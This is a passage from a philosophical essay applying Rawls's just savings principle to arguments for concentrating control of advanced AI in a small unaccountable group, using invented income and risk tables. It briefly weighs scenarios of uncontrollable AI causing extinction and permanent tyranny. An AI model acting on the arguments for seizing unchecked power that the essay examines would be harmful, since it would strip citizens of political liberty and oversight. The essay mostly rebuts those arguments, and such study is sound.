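| Fairly rich, with nearly just institutions | 400 | 15% | 340 | 67% | 133 |
| Just institutions secure | 600 | 0% | 600 | 67% | 200 |

The utilitarian rule requires even the poorest society to save two-thirds of its small income, and the richest to save the same share to further enrich descendants who will be richer anyway.

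Arrow's simple model exaggerates the rate for an ordinary economy, where each extra machine adds less than the one before. But if Trammell and Patel are right about full automation, advanced AI would make the real economy more like the model, and a utilitarian would have more reason to demand heavy saving from people alive now.

Arrow also gives an example, adapted from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, in which only one generation can make an investment that brings a small benefit to every later generation. Because the generations never end, the small gains add up to more than any loss the investing generation could suffer. That generation therefore ought to keep giving up more until it has almost nothing left. Longtermist arguments that weigh the interests of the living against those of a very large future population can have a similar structure.

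To avoid such results, Arrow gives up Ramsey's equal treatment of present and future. He tentatively suggests a pure time preference of about 1 per cent a year, arguing that a generation may give its own interests some extra weight. In the simple model, a time preference of ρ changes the best saving rate to (α − ρ)/(ηα). If capital returns 5 per cent and η is 1.5, Arrow's 1 per cent lowers the rate from 67 to 53 per cent, which is still very high.

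Rawls rejects discounting the interests of later people merely because they live later. He argues that the parties have no reason to favour one period over another, since it is as arbitrary for people today to discount the future as it would be for future people to discount the present. A society that discounts in this way lets the living exploit their position in time. He regards discounting as a way to offset the effects of a mistaken principle, and the figure of 53 per cent suggests that it can do this poorly. The just savings principle instead limits the burden on the living without treating later people as less important.

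### Why self-interested parties would agree to save

Rawls has to explain why the parties would choose to save at all, since they all belong to one generation and cannot change what earlier generations saved. He changed his explanation more than once.

In 1971 Rawls answered that each party represents a family line and cares about its descendants. The philosopher Jane English objected that he had built his conclusion into his premises. Brandstedt (2016), in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position*, adds that leaving later people nothing is probably unfair for some reason other than a lack of care. Most parents care a great deal about their children, yet their societies keep changing the climate.

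The economists Arrow and Partha Dasgupta concluded that generations who care about their descendants may make plans that the descendants will not carry out. For example, the first generation might favour a plan that gives a great deal to its grandchildren and less to the people after them. When the grandchildren grow up, they have their own children to think about and prefer a different plan. According to the HET Website, Guillermo Calvo later showed that such reversals are possible but not inevitable.

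Rawls could have included every generation, past and future, in the original position, but he refused because this would "stretch fantasy too far". The philosopher Andreas Mogensen gives a better reason in *The good news about just saving*. A society's rate of saving affects who meets whom and when they have children, and so which people come to exist. The participants in the original position therefore could not be identified until they had already chosen how much to save.

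The revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* still assumes that the parties represent family lines, but adds that they must choose a principle they would wish all earlier generations to have followed. In his later books Rawls drops the family lines and relies on this condition alone. He credits the idea to Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, and acknowledges that English (1977) reached it independently. *Justice between generations*, English's paper, points out that Rawls was describing a world in which everyone complies with just principles. The parties can therefore assume that other generations save justly too, and if those generations do, agreeing to save is not against the parties' interests.

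Brandstedt objects that the new condition requires the parties to have one particular desire, and that it seems to serve no purpose in the theory except to produce the answer Rawls wanted. In *A Transgenerational Difference Principle* (2009), Daniel Attas tries to derive the condition from a rule Rawls already accepted, that a principle must not defeat itself when everyone follows it. But as both Brandstedt and Mogensen reply, every generation could save nothing without contradiction.

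Mogensen also asks what it means to "want" earlier generations to have followed a principle. If the parties want whatever would have been best for them, they will want their ancestors to have saved as much as possible, and the schedule will be harsh. But if they would never have been born under a different rate of saving, they may want their ancestors to have done exactly what they did, however unjust.

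His solution is to say more about how the parties reason. Causal decision theory recommends the act that can be expected to cause the best results. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that you would be most pleased to learn you were going to choose. The two theories give different answers to Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one that visibly contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing in it if she expected you to take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because that gets you $1,000 more whatever the predictor did. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so almost always get $1,000,000.

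The parties face a similar choice. Suppose a generation has 130 units if its predecessors saved and 100 if they did not, and saving uses up 10. By causal reasoning, it should save nothing, because it will then be 10 better off whether or not its predecessors saved. But in Rawls's ideal theory, all generations follow whatever principle the parties choose. If the parties choose saving, they learn that their predecessors saved too and end up with 120, whereas if they reject it, they learn that their predecessors saved nothing and end up with 100. By evidential reasoning, they should agree to save, even though they cannot change the past.

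This also removes the worry about never being born, because the parties already know that they exist, whichever principle they choose.

Evidential decision theory is controversial, but Mogensen argues that relying on it is not just another adjustment made to get the right answer, because Rawls already needed it. Rawls ignores the possibility that the parties will disagree, on the ground that they all reason alike. This is easy to justify if each party treats its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose, and much harder if each considers only what its choice will cause.

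Mogensen uses the same idea to answer an objection from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. Suppose the parties could choose a principle under which each generation consumes everything and leaves no descendants. They might infer from its availability that they must be the first generation, since later people could not prevent their own existence. They would then choose it and save nothing. Mogensen argues that the inference works only if the parties think their choice causes later generations to exist. If the choice is merely evidence about how many generations there are, they might prefer to learn that there are many, most of them richer than the first.

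Brandstedt would leave the parties' reasoning unchanged and add to the list of primary goods. He borrows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's observation that many activities, such as cancer research or keeping up a tradition, would lose much of their point if the world ended soon after our deaths. People with very different plans therefore share an interest in the survival of the things they value, and the parties would agree to save to protect that interest. It gives them good reason to keep a society going but little reason to make later people rich.

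Mogensen leaves open whether his repair would make the duty to save closer to Rawls's modest schedule or to the heavy demands of longtermists. He says that the parties must weigh what they would give up by saving against the good news that their ancestors saved, and that the balance depends on how they deal with uncertainty.

### Whether saving should ever stop

Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, tries to settle how the parties deal with uncertainty. He starts from the possibility that they might be the first generation to save, which saves for others and receives nothing. He compares three principles using hypothetical income levels, where 5 is enough to sustain just institutions.

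| Principle | First generation | Second | Third | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rawls's two stages | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Saving without end | 1 | 3 | 4 | More than 5 |

Parties using maximin would choose no saving, because its worst outcome is 2, compared with 1 under saving. Picchio argues that they should instead use maximax, choosing the option with the best possible outcome. He thinks this gamble is reasonable when nobody can estimate the probabilities, there is a lot to gain, and even the worst outcome is bearable. He considers all three conditions met because the parties do not know how many generations there will be and early rates of saving are low. Under maximax, the parties would prefer Rawls's two stages to no saving.

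But by the same reasoning they would prefer endless saving to Rawls's two stages, because later generations would be even richer. Picchio defends Rawls's method and accepts this conclusion. He argues that justice requires continuing economic growth, so the duty to save never ends, though he knows that Rawls would have rejected this.

Maximax is a risky basis for a duty that is supposed to be modest. A party that looks only at the best outcome will favour the faster of two schedules that both lead to endless growth, at least until the burden on some generation becomes unbearable. Picchio avoids very high rates by stipulating that the burdens stay light.

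He also considers a schedule that keeps every generation at 1 except the last, which inherits an immense fortune. Maximax seems to favour it. He replies that the parties cannot imagine themselves as the last generation, because Rawls thinks of society as cooperation that continues from one generation to the next. This reply excludes the schedule from the options but does not explain what is wrong with using all the earlier generations to enrich the last.

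His appeal to reciprocity is more persuasive. Under endless saving, every generation after the first receives from its predecessors and adds something for its successors, whereas under Rawls's schedule, people in the steady state enjoy what others built up and only have to maintain it. Picchio also cites the economist Benjamin Friedman, who links growth to openness and democracy, and stagnation to their decline. He admits that the link is controversial. If it holds, some further growth may be part of maintaining just institutions, and Rawls's own theory would give him a reason to require it.

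Even then, the extra duty to save would not entitle anyone to take away political liberties such as the vote. According to Picchio, the savings principle ranks below the basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. It does take priority over the difference principle, so the duty would reduce what a government can do for the present poor.

Steven Wall draws a more radical conclusion in *Just savings and the difference principle*, first published in 2003. He takes Rawls's savings principle to be prioritarian, meaning that benefits to worse-off people count for more, but a large enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh a loss to the worse-off. Suppose someone with an income of 50 loses 10 so that someone with 100 can gain 40. If losses and gains to the poorer person count double, the loss counts as 20 and the gain as 40, so the trade is justified on a prioritarian view, but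 the difference principle forbids it. Wall argues that if Rawls allows such trades between generations, he has reason to allow them among contemporaries, and should replace the difference principle with something less egalitarian.

If Wall is right, saving might continue well past the point where Rawls would stop it. A defender of the accumulation argument could also use Wall's reasoning to excuse large inequalities of income among the living. Picchio replies that the difference principle rests on reciprocity among people who can benefit one another, not on giving extra weight to the worse-off. That explains why different rules might apply within a generation and between generations, but it does not show which rule is right where reciprocity is missing. Wall's challenge to the savings principle itself therefore remains.

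Other philosophers keep the two stages but question whether growth has to stop. In later work, Brandstedt applies a priority principle while a society is building its institutions and the difference principle once it only has to maintain them. He doubts that this must lead to an economy without growth. Attas also allows saving beyond the steady state if it benefits the least advantaged. A just society may then pursue growth, but later people are not entitled to it.

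Frédéric Gaspart and Axel Gosseries take the strictest view. They think that once a society has secured just institutions, it should normally neither run down its capital nor add to it. *Theories of intergenerational justice* (Gosseries 2008) explains that extra saving wrongs the poorest members of the generation that saves. If a generation is about to leave its successors 10 more than it inherited, it could give that 10 to its own poor instead. Passing it on might help the poor of the next generation, but even without it they would be at least as well off as the present poor.

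The rule has exceptions. If people could foresee an earthquake that would affect their successors but not them, Gosseries thinks they would have to save enough to keep the next generation from being worse off than they are. Most people will still find it odd that parents could wrong anyone by leaving a country richer than they found it, and Gosseries admits that the view is counter-intuitive. But it is hard to reject if one holds that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible, whichever generation they belong to.

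Gaspart and Gosseries also give a different reason for saving during the accumulation stage. Early saving makes the poorest generation poorer, which the difference principle would forbid, but they justify it by the priority of liberty, because a society needs some wealth before it can reliably protect the basic liberties. In support, Gosseries suggests that democracies may be more likely to survive as they grow richer.

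Gaspart and Gosseries's reasoning allows one generation to lose income for the sake of later people's freedom, because it ranks liberty above income. An advocate of concentrated control cannot use that ranking to justify taking political power from people and giving it to a small group, because those people would lose liberty itself.

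## Why Rawls denies that later gains can justify unequal power now

Rawls discusses an older version of the accumulation argument in §46 of *A Theory of Justice*. He imagines critics who accept a duty to save but object to the upper limit he puts on it. They think a society may require more of the living than the just savings principle allows if the benefits will be very large and long-lasting. Some of them would also accept "inequalities in wealth and authority" that violate his second principle if the later economic and social benefits are large enough.

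People who want a few to control AI for the sake of later wealth are asking others to give up more than these critics did, because control without effective checks also reduces political liberty, which the first principle protects. If Rawls is right to reject his critics' argument, he has even more reason to reject concentrated control as a way to create wealth.

Rawls's reply applies even if the benefits are large and certain. He looks at how some well-known defenders of inequality argued and works out what they would have had to show.

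### Keynes and the uneaten cake

In "Europe Before the War", a chapter of *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919), Keynes described how Europe built up capital before the First World War. Much of the growth in income went to a new class of rich people who had not grown up spending heavily and preferred the power of investing to the pleasure of consuming. Keynes argued that a society that divided its wealth fairly could never have built up so much capital, and he saw this as the main justification of capitalism. He thought people would long ago have found the system intolerable if the rich had spent the money on themselves.

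Rawls interprets Keynes as saying that the workers themselves were better off than they would have been under any other arrangement possible at the time. On this interpretation, the system had many apparent injustices, but nobody could have removed them and also improved the workers' lives. Rawls therefore doesn't think Keynes meant that the poor of 1880 had to go short so that people in 1920 could live well, although that is what the argument looks like.

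Suppose a labourer in 1880 lived on 50 under the unequal system and would have lived on 45 under any workable alternative, while his grandchildren would live on 100 under the unequal system and 60 under the alternative. Rawls lets a defender of the system cite the labourer's extra 5. If the alternative would have given the labourer 55 instead, the defence fails, because the extra 40 goes to his grandchildren and not to him. As a blog commentary, *Rawls, Just Savings and Priority Principles* (2011), points out, even a successful defence would show only that the condition of the poor was preferable to the alternatives, not that it was right.

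Keynes probably did not mean what Rawls takes him to mean, and Rawls says only that Keynes "presumably" held this view. Keynes did report some continuous improvement in the daily life of most people. He also thought the "cake" was so small that nobody would have been much better off if society had shared it out. But he compared the railways to the pyramids, as a monument to posterity built by workers who were not free to consume the full equivalent of their efforts. Society, he wrote, was working for "the future security and improvement of the race". On this reading, Keynes was making the argument that Rawls rejects. Rawls's principle does not depend on which reading is right, since he uses Keynes only as an illustration and does not ask whether the economic history is correct.

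Keynes also called the system a "double bluff or deception". The workers accepted a small share of the cake out of ignorance or powerlessness, or because custom and authority persuaded or compelled them. The capitalists could call the best part of it theirs, on the unspoken condition that they ate very little of it. Keynes believed the war had exposed the bluff by showing workers that everybody could consume more. He thought capitalists who no longer trusted the future might start spending while they still could.

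The old arrangement is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants a small group of AI owners to accumulate capital for future generations, because it relied on the owners' restraint, which nobody could enforce. Rawls thinks a society should raise investment by giving the rich more than they can decently spend only in special circumstances, which include an unusually frugal capitalist class.

### Burke, Hegel and a class born to govern

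The society Keynes described also denied most people a fair chance of reaching its best positions. Rawls therefore turns to two writers who openly defended that kind of exclusion, the Anglo-Irish statesman Edmund Burke in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) and the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel in *Philosophy of Right* (1821). Their reasoning resembles the stewardship argument, since both wanted some of a country's rulers to be secure enough in their positions to look beyond the next contest for office.

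Burke thought that families with inherited wealth gave a country stability. At worst they were "the ballast in the vessel of the commonwealth", and their wish to hand property down helped to perpetuate society. He wanted to give people of high birth some preference without reserving power for them, and he thought that the road from obscurity to power should not be too easy. When others complained that twenty-four million people ought to prevail over two hundred thousand, he replied that a constitution is not a problem of arithmetic.

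Hegel favoured landowning families because their wealth did not depend on the state, trade, or the favour of the government or the crowd. To keep them independent, he supported primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits the whole estate. Members of this class would enter the legislature by birth, without election. Hegel admitted that primogeniture demanded hard sacrifices, since parents could not divide their property equally among children they loved equally. He thought it desirable only for its political effects.

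Rawls replies that it isn't enough that such a class benefits the whole of society, including the poorest. Fair opportunity ranks above the difference principle, so a higher income cannot make up for being shut out of offices. Burke and Hegel would have to claim that opening those offices would disrupt society and its economy so badly that the disadvantaged would have even fewer opportunities. Rawls does not decide whether that is ever true. He says such claims can seem self-serving and hypocritical, but he accepts that they have the right form.

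Burke argued that great fortunes form a rampart around small ones, so a shopkeeper's savings are safer in a country with rich lords. But this security doesn't replace the opportunity the shopkeeper has lost. One of Burke's examples of a person unfit to rule is a working tallow chandler, or candle maker. To pass Rawls's test, Burke would have to show that the chandler's children had better prospects of a good position with the hereditary lords than without them.

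Even Hegel wanted more of a check on rulers than concentrated control of AI would provide. He believed senior officials understood the needs of the state better than any assembly and could do what was best without one, but he still wanted an assembly, partly because officials who expect public criticism take more care over their work.

### What each burden must achieve

At the end of §46, Rawls sets out the conditions under which a society may depart from his principles. The table lists the three that bear on concentrated control and, for each, an example of a benefit that would fail to meet it.

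| Burden on the living | What its defender must show | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Saving above the just rate | It eases, on balance, the burden of the people who bear the hardship | Later generations become richer |
| Unequal opportunity | It enlarges the opportunities of those who have less | The poor receive higher incomes |
| Unequal basic liberty | It serves liberty, and those who have less liberty could accept it | Any economic or social gain, however large |

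In every row, the gain must go to the people who bear the burden. Benefits to other people, however many, do not justify a person's loss. In the last two rows, the gain must also be of the same kind as the loss, so only opportunity can make up for lost opportunity, and only liberty for lost liberty.

Rawls makes the requirement about liberty especially strict in his 1981 lecture. He holds that a society may not restrict basic liberties for greater efficiency, even when the people who benefit are the ones who lose the liberty. In his view, even in wartime a government could not justify a discriminatory draft by arguing that it was the least disruptive way to raise an army. A defender of concentrated control therefore could not, on Rawls's view, justify it by offering to pay citizens for the political influence they lose.

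The rule allows some unequal liberty. In §37 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls discusses John Stuart Mill's proposal for plural voting, which would give educated people extra votes. Mill argued that uneducated people would benefit too, as a ship's passengers benefit from letting the captain steer. Rawls replies that plural voting would have to better protect the other liberties of those with fewer votes. If it did, and if some people could be identified as wiser judges of the common good, he thinks it might be perfectly just.

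The inequality Mill proposed was limited, so it gives little support to an advocate of concentrated control who compares the controllers to ships' captains. Under his proposal, uneducated people would keep their votes, and educated people would have enough influence to block unfair laws but not enough to pass unfair laws of their own. The power of a group that nobody can effectively check has no such limit. The comparison also assumes that captain and passengers want to reach the same port, and passengers who doubt this have good reason to want a way to remove the captain.

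Concentrated control of AI would restrict political liberty, so a defender could not justify it as mere regulation. In the lecture, Rawls distinguishes between regulating a liberty and restricting it. Rules of order regulate a debate by deciding who speaks when, and without them nobody would be heard. Such rules leave the central uses of the liberty intact and apply to everyone equally. Concentrated control goes well beyond such rules because the controllers of AI would decide which side wins.

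### Why a duty to save cannot cost anyone their political power

A defender of concentrated control may still think the just savings principle supports their case. If the living have a duty to later generations, perhaps they must give up some power to fulfil it.

The savings principle ranks too low to justify unequal power. Because it limits only the difference principle, it can reduce the social minimum. If a government could afford to guarantee everyone an income of 30, but justice requires it to save 5 for each person, the guarantee falls to 25. The savings principle cannot restrict voting or holding office, which higher-ranking principles protect, so a president cannot cite it as a reason to cancel an election.

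One could resist this conclusion by arguing that saving to build just institutions shares the priority Rawls gives to liberty. Gaspart and Gosseries (2007), in *Are generational savings unjust?*, use that priority to explain why a generation may lose income. Rawls allows more than that in §39, where he writes that it may be necessary to give up part of the political liberties and part of fair opportunity to turn a less fortunate society into one where everyone can fully enjoy all the basic liberties.

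This passage helps an advocate of concentrated control more than any other in the book, but it sets three conditions. The society must face circumstances that it cannot change at present. It must first secure the more central liberties, such as freedom of conscience and freedom from slavery. And the changes it is making must lead to a time when the restrictions can no longer be justified. Rawls is thinking of places like eighteenth-century Britain, where he suggests unequal representation might have been a permissible adjustment to historical limits. A rich democracy that already holds free elections would move in the opposite direction if it gave up effective political influence to grow faster.

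### Whether later people count among the burden-bearers

The rules in the table require a gain for "those" who bear a burden. "Those" may mean the people who bear the burden now, or it may mean a group, such as the least advantaged, whose members change from one generation to the next. If Rawls means the group, a benefit to the poor of 2100 could make up for a loss to the poor of 2030.

Several passages support reading the least favoured as a group that exists across generations, rather than as particular individuals. Rawls writes in §44 that the difference principle concerns the long-term prospects of the least favoured, extending over future generations. He has representatives of this group "as it extends over time" set the savings rate. In discussing Burke and Hegel, he asks how opening public offices would affect the disadvantaged "in the long run anyway". Even his defence of Keynes refers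 to the working class, though a labourer who died in 1875 gained nothing from the higher wages of 1910. Throughout, Rawls reasons about representative positions in society, not named individuals.

Other passages favour the people who bear the burden now. Rawls says that anyone defending a society's breach of the limits on saving must show that keeping to them would have injured "those on whom the injustice falls" even more. He also denies that Keynes justified the hardships of the poor by the greater welfare of later generations. Rawls would have had no reason to deny this if a benefit to later workers could justify a loss to earlier ones.

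The purpose of the rule on excessive saving supports the same conclusion. Saving more than the just rate usually makes later people richer, including the poor among them. If their gain could excuse the burden of saving, almost any rate would pass the test, however harsh. The rule would then set no real limit, but Rawls introduces it to illustrate the upper limit on what one generation can owe another.

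In §39, Rawls imagines city-states that have always killed their prisoners of war and now agree to enslave them. He thinks this might be less unjust than the old custom, since all the citizens run the risk of capture and the slaves would otherwise be dead. But he assumes that the slaves' children are born free, and holds that nothing in the argument would justify hereditary slavery. The argument applies only when a burden saves the people who bear it from something worse.

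On balance, the text better supports the narrower reading, on which the gain must reach the people who bear the burden. The evidence is strongest for excessive saving. It is weaker for unequal opportunity, because "in the long run" could easily cover more than one lifetime. For unequal liberty, Rawls says we must always judge the situation from the point of view of those with less liberty, but his remarks on less fortunate societies suggest that some people may have to wait for a freedom that only their descendants will enjoy.

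The choice between the readings matters less for concentrated control than it first appears, because anyone who counts later members of the group as beneficiaries must also count their losses. If the controllers keep their power, the poor of 2100 will have higher incomes than their grandparents but no more political influence, so including them adds losses of liberty as well as gains in income.

### Twenty controllers and a threefold rise in income

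Suppose twenty people take control of the most capable AI in a rich democracy. Citizens still vote, but the legislature can no longer overrule the twenty on anything important. The twenty reinvest profits that would otherwise pay for a higher social minimum, so the economy grows faster. The table gives invented incomes for the least advantaged people in each generation.

| Generation | Control shared | Twenty in control |
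|---|---|---|
| Present | 40 | 36 |
| Children | 55 | 70 |
| Grandchildren | 70 | 120 |
| Great-grandchildren | 90 | 120 |
| Great-great-grandchildren and later | 120 | 120 |

Incomes triple two generations sooner if the twenty are in control. The living poor lose 4 and the next three generations gain 15, 50 and 30, a net gain of 91. Someone who simply adds up incomes will approve, unless they put a very high value on lost political influence.

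**Saving.** The living poor pay for the extra investment, which leaves them with 36 instead of 40. The arrangement therefore fails on the narrower reading. It passes on the wider reading because later members of the same group gain far more than the 4 that the living poor lose.

**Opportunity.** The twenty choose their own successors, so nobody else has a fair chance of reaching the most powerful positions in the country. A defender could reply that a richer society will have better schools and more interesting jobs. That is the right kind of argument, but the figures don't support it because they cover only income. The twenty could partly meet the objection by filling vacancies through an open examination. Competition for the positions would then be fair, but the rulers would still be unaccountable and everyone else would have no more political liberty than before.

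The arrangement fails on liberty under either reading, because the living lose effective political influence and, in the example, neither they nor anyone after them gains greater protection for their other liberties.

If AI raised incomes so quickly that the living poor reached 120 themselves, the arrangement would pass the test for saving on both readings. It would still fail the test for liberty, because Rawls does not let a society trade people's basic liberties for higher incomes, even when the gain is large.

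Many people will doubt this. In a country with 200 million voters, one vote hardly ever decides anything, while an income of 120 instead of 40 would change a family's life. If most of the poor would gladly make the exchange, it seems odd to say they could not accept it.

Rawls refuses for two main reasons. First, equal political rights, when their fair value is guaranteed, support citizens' self-respect by making it public that everyone has an equal voice in setting the terms on which they live together. Second, citizens need political power to protect everything else they have. Rawls observes in §36 that people who gain a political advantage can often use the state and its laws to entrench their position. Citizens who had given up their influence could not make the twenty pay them the promised 120. Generous payments would not have satisfied Rawls either, since in his later work he rejected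 welfare-state capitalism mainly because it does not try to guarantee the fair value of political liberty.

These are good reasons to value political liberty highly, but they may not justify giving it absolute priority. Robert Taylor's *Rawls's Defense of the Priority of Liberty* examines the three arguments for that priority in *A Theory of Justice* and concludes that two of them fail, wholly or in part. Taylor argues that Rawls moves too quickly from showing that the basic liberties serve an important purpose to concluding that they outrank everything else. Political equality supports self-respect, for example, but so does a decent income, and a large enough rise in income might do more for a poor person's self-respect than a vote does. Taylor then reconstructs Rawls's defence on Kantian grounds. Anyone who gives liberty great weight but not absolute priority will have to admit that some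 level of income could justify handing control to the twenty, provided that people actually received the money.

The comparison between the two columns also depends on what would happen if control were shared, and in that case the great-great-grandchildren in the example would still reach 120. The twenty only make the same wealth arrive sooner, and the generations who gain would have been richer than the living poor anyway. If growth continued past 120, every later generation would benefit from the head start, and the total gain could grow without limit. But it would go to people who were already rich, at the expense of the poorest generation in the series.

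For Rawls, this doesn't change the result on liberty, since the arrangement had already failed. But a defender can no longer claim that the living must accept a heavier burden so that a poor society can afford just institutions. Their descendants will be able to afford those institutions anyway, and the duty to save stops once the institutions are secure. The change also matters to people who reject Rawls's ranking. On a prioritarian view, like the one Wall attributes to the savings principle in *Just savings and the difference principle*, a benefit counts for less when it goes to people who would have been well off without it.

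The living also do not owe one another the fastest possible growth. Rawls clarified this in later work, and Picchio illustrates it with three distributions, in which the worse-off and better-off groups receive 3 and 3, 4 and 6, or 5 and 12. The third is best for the worse-off but requires very high productivity. A society may settle for the second, and arguably the first, if its members would rather not work so hard. Since the living poor cannot demand maximum growth from their contemporaries, later and richer people have little basis for demanding it from earlier generations.

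The answer could be different if shared control left later generations too poor to keep courts open and hold honest elections. Concentrated control might then secure liberty as well as income, and its defender could at least offer the kind of benefit that Rawls's rule on liberty requires.

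## Whether the risk of extinction or permanent tyranny changes the answer

AI disasters, like poverty, could leave later generations without courts and elections. An AI that nobody can control might kill everyone, or a war fought with AI might wreck every government capable of holding a vote. A defender of concentrated control who starts from these dangers promises survival rather than comfort. The defender can argue within Rawls's theory that concentration protects the institutions Rawls cares about, or claim that theories like his must give way when so much is at stake.

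### Concentrated control as upkeep

People must continue to look after just institutions even after those institutions are secure and the duty to save has ended. If uncontrolled AI would destroy these institutions, preventing that destruction is closer to maintaining them than to building up capital.

Rawls also lets a less fortunate society restrict political liberty if that is necessary to make all the basic liberties possible later. If a country may do this to create a just constitution, it would be strange to forbid it from doing so to preserve one it already has.

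The exchange would also give up some liberties to protect others, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would end even the liberties Rawls considers more central than political ones. In §35 of *A Theory of Justice*, he asks whether a tolerant society must tolerate people who would destroy it, and writes that justice does not require anyone to "stand idly by while others destroy the basis of their existence".

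That passage supports the defender's case less than it seems to. It lets a society restrain the people who endanger it, so it would justify stopping a reckless company from training a system that might escape control, but not taking political influence from a bus driver who has never trained an AI system.

### Spending the inheritance

The main reply to the upkeep argument is that political equality is one of the things each generation is supposed to pass on, so a generation that suspends it for safety gives up part of what it was meant to protect. The skills of self-government, which Rawls counts as part of a society's capital, also fade when nobody uses them.

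The reply has a limit, because selling some of the paintings is better than losing them all in a fire. People who lose the right to elect their government may regain it, but extinction is permanent. Still, the defender can no longer claim that the rescue requires only a minor sacrifice. If the controllers never gave up their power, the living would have failed to pass on just institutions, much as they would have if AI had destroyed those institutions.

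Suppose a country has three options, with invented figures for the risks. Under loosely shared control, the risk of extinction is 20 per cent. Concentrated control would cut it to 5 per cent. Strict limits on everyone, enforced by a body that the legislature can overrule, would cut it to 8 per cent. If humanity survives, the chance of permanent tyranny is 25 per cent under concentrated control and 5 per cent under each of the other two options.

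| Arrangement | Extinction | Permanent tyranny | Just institutions survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely shared control | 20% | 4% | 76% |
| Concentrated control | 5% | 24% | 71% |
| Strict limits on everyone | 8% | 5% | 87% |

Concentrated control removes three-quarters of the risk of extinction but still leaves just institutions a little less likely to survive. It would do better than loosely shared control if the risk of extinction under shared control were above 25 per cent, and better than strict limits if those worked so badly that they also left a risk above 25 per cent. So the upkeep argument holds when catastrophe is likely, concentration would avert it, and no arrangement with less inequality would do nearly as well, and the reply holds in all other cases.

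Rawls allows limits on freedom of conscience only when damage to public order is reasonably certain or imminent, and when the evidence for it is of a kind that everyone can accept. Forecasts of AI catastrophe do not meet that standard at present. Even Bostrom leaves open whether his vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

A defender of concentrated control may think this standard of evidence absurdly high for an irreversible disaster, since people install smoke alarms without waiting until a fire is reasonably certain. The objection is fair, especially since Rawls ranks freedom of conscience above political liberty. But smoke alarms are cheap, and the more a precaution takes from people, the better the evidence for it ought to be.

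Rawls's example of Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau is a warning here. Both favoured only limited toleration because they thought it evident that some believers and unbelievers would endanger public order. Rawls presumes that more historical experience would have changed their minds. Other people could gather that experience and argue from it, but this would be harder under a group that could ignore or suppress its critics.

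Rawls treats equal and unequal restrictions differently, so it matters whether less unequal means are available. A rule that nobody may train a very powerful model without a licence applies equally to everyone, and it hardly needs special justification, since building AI is not a basic liberty. Concentrated control gives some people less political liberty than others, so its defender must show that those with less could accept it. That requires showing that equal restrictions would fail, not just that they would be slow or awkward.

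A defender of concentrated control cannot avoid probabilities by appealing to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Extinction is about as bad as outcomes get, and it is the worst outcome under concentrated control too, because a small group can lose control of its AI like anybody else. Rawls also recommends maximin only in special situations, including one in which the chooser can secure a satisfactory minimum and cares little for more. Concentrated control does not secure such a minimum, because nobody could hold the controllers to it.

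### The Stakes-Sensitivity Argument

Someone may find all this too scrupulous when everybody might die. The Stakes-Sensitivity Argument, which Schmidt and Barrett adapt from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, gives that impatience a precise form:

1. When outcomes could be vastly better or worse, the stakes largely outweigh considerations such as justice and legitimacy, and consequences largely determine which institutions we should choose.
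2. When a choice of institutions would significantly affect the long-term future, in expectation, the stakes are that high. ("In expectation" means after weighting each outcome by its probability.)
3. So when a choice of institutions would significantly affect the long-term future, consequences largely determine which we should choose.

Most people accept something like the first premise in a war or a natural disaster. Even the libertarian Robert Nozick held that preventing "catastrophic moral horrors" might override individual rights.

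The second premise rests on the number of people who may be born. Greaves and MacAskill think that if humanity stays on Earth, a plausible expected number is 10¹⁴, or about 10,000 future people for each person now alive. They regard this as a lower bound. Their estimates range from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴⁵ if there is even a small chance that humanity will settle other star systems or that future minds will be digital. Schmidt and Barrett advise strong skepticism about all such figures.

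On the lowest estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 100 million future lives in expectation. A benefit that large can outweigh any harm, so a government could cite the figure to defend almost any seizure of power that made humanity slightly safer.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanaticism. Schmidt and Barrett illustrate it with a choice between saving a hundred lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. The gamble saves a thousand lives in expectation, so a simple calculation favours it, though many people think that absurd. They add that institutions usually have a much better chance of making a difference than individuals do. Concentrated control might cut the risk a good deal, in which case defending it would not require fanaticism. But its defenders must produce evidence that the effect is large, and the size of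 the future can't substitute for that evidence.

The estimates also depend on how high the risk of extinction is after the present danger has passed. If it stayed at 0.1 per cent a year, humanity could expect to last about a thousand more years, and its chance of lasting ten thousand would be roughly 1 in 22,000. Averting one catastrophe would then save far fewer people than 10¹⁴. Longtermists who look millions of years ahead therefore need to argue that we live in a "time of perils", after which the risk will become very low.

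A defender of temporary control has to explain why the risk would stay low after the controllers step down, because if their control is what keeps it low, they can never step down.

### Emergencies and the right to rule

Many theories of democracy make an exception for very high stakes. *High Stakes Instrumentalism* (Halstead 2016) argues that almost all democratic theorists, including those who value equal political influence for its own sake, would use an undemocratic procedure if it were the only way to prevent a severe injustice. Tom Christiano, for example, would let undemocratic institutions protect liberal rights and an economic minimum. Halstead counts Rawls among these theorists because Rawls would let a majority violate the difference principle but not deny people their basic needs.

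Halstead thinks democracies commit severe injustices all the time. His examples include long prison sentences for drug offences, factory farming and weak climate policy, and he suggests that the neglect of catastrophic risks is another. An advocate of concentrated control could conclude that we should take control of AI away from voters and give it to people who understand the technology.

Halstead does not defend the claim that undemocratic procedures would do better, and says he is unsure whether it is true. His principle also favors neither kind of procedure when a democratic one would prevent the same disaster. If a licensing law and twenty unaccountable people would both keep AI safe, a country may choose the law simply because it treats citizens as equals.

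Halstead cites judicial review, in which unelected judges strike down laws that a majority supports, as an undemocratic procedure already in wide use. These judges can stop a majority from doing something terrible, but they cannot run the country. Judicial review adds a check on power, whereas concentrated control removes such checks.

We should also ask whether a failure to control AI would be the voters' fault. In Halstead's cases, bad policies persist largely because they are popular. If most citizens wanted stricter limits on AI but lobbying blocked them, the remedy would be more democracy.

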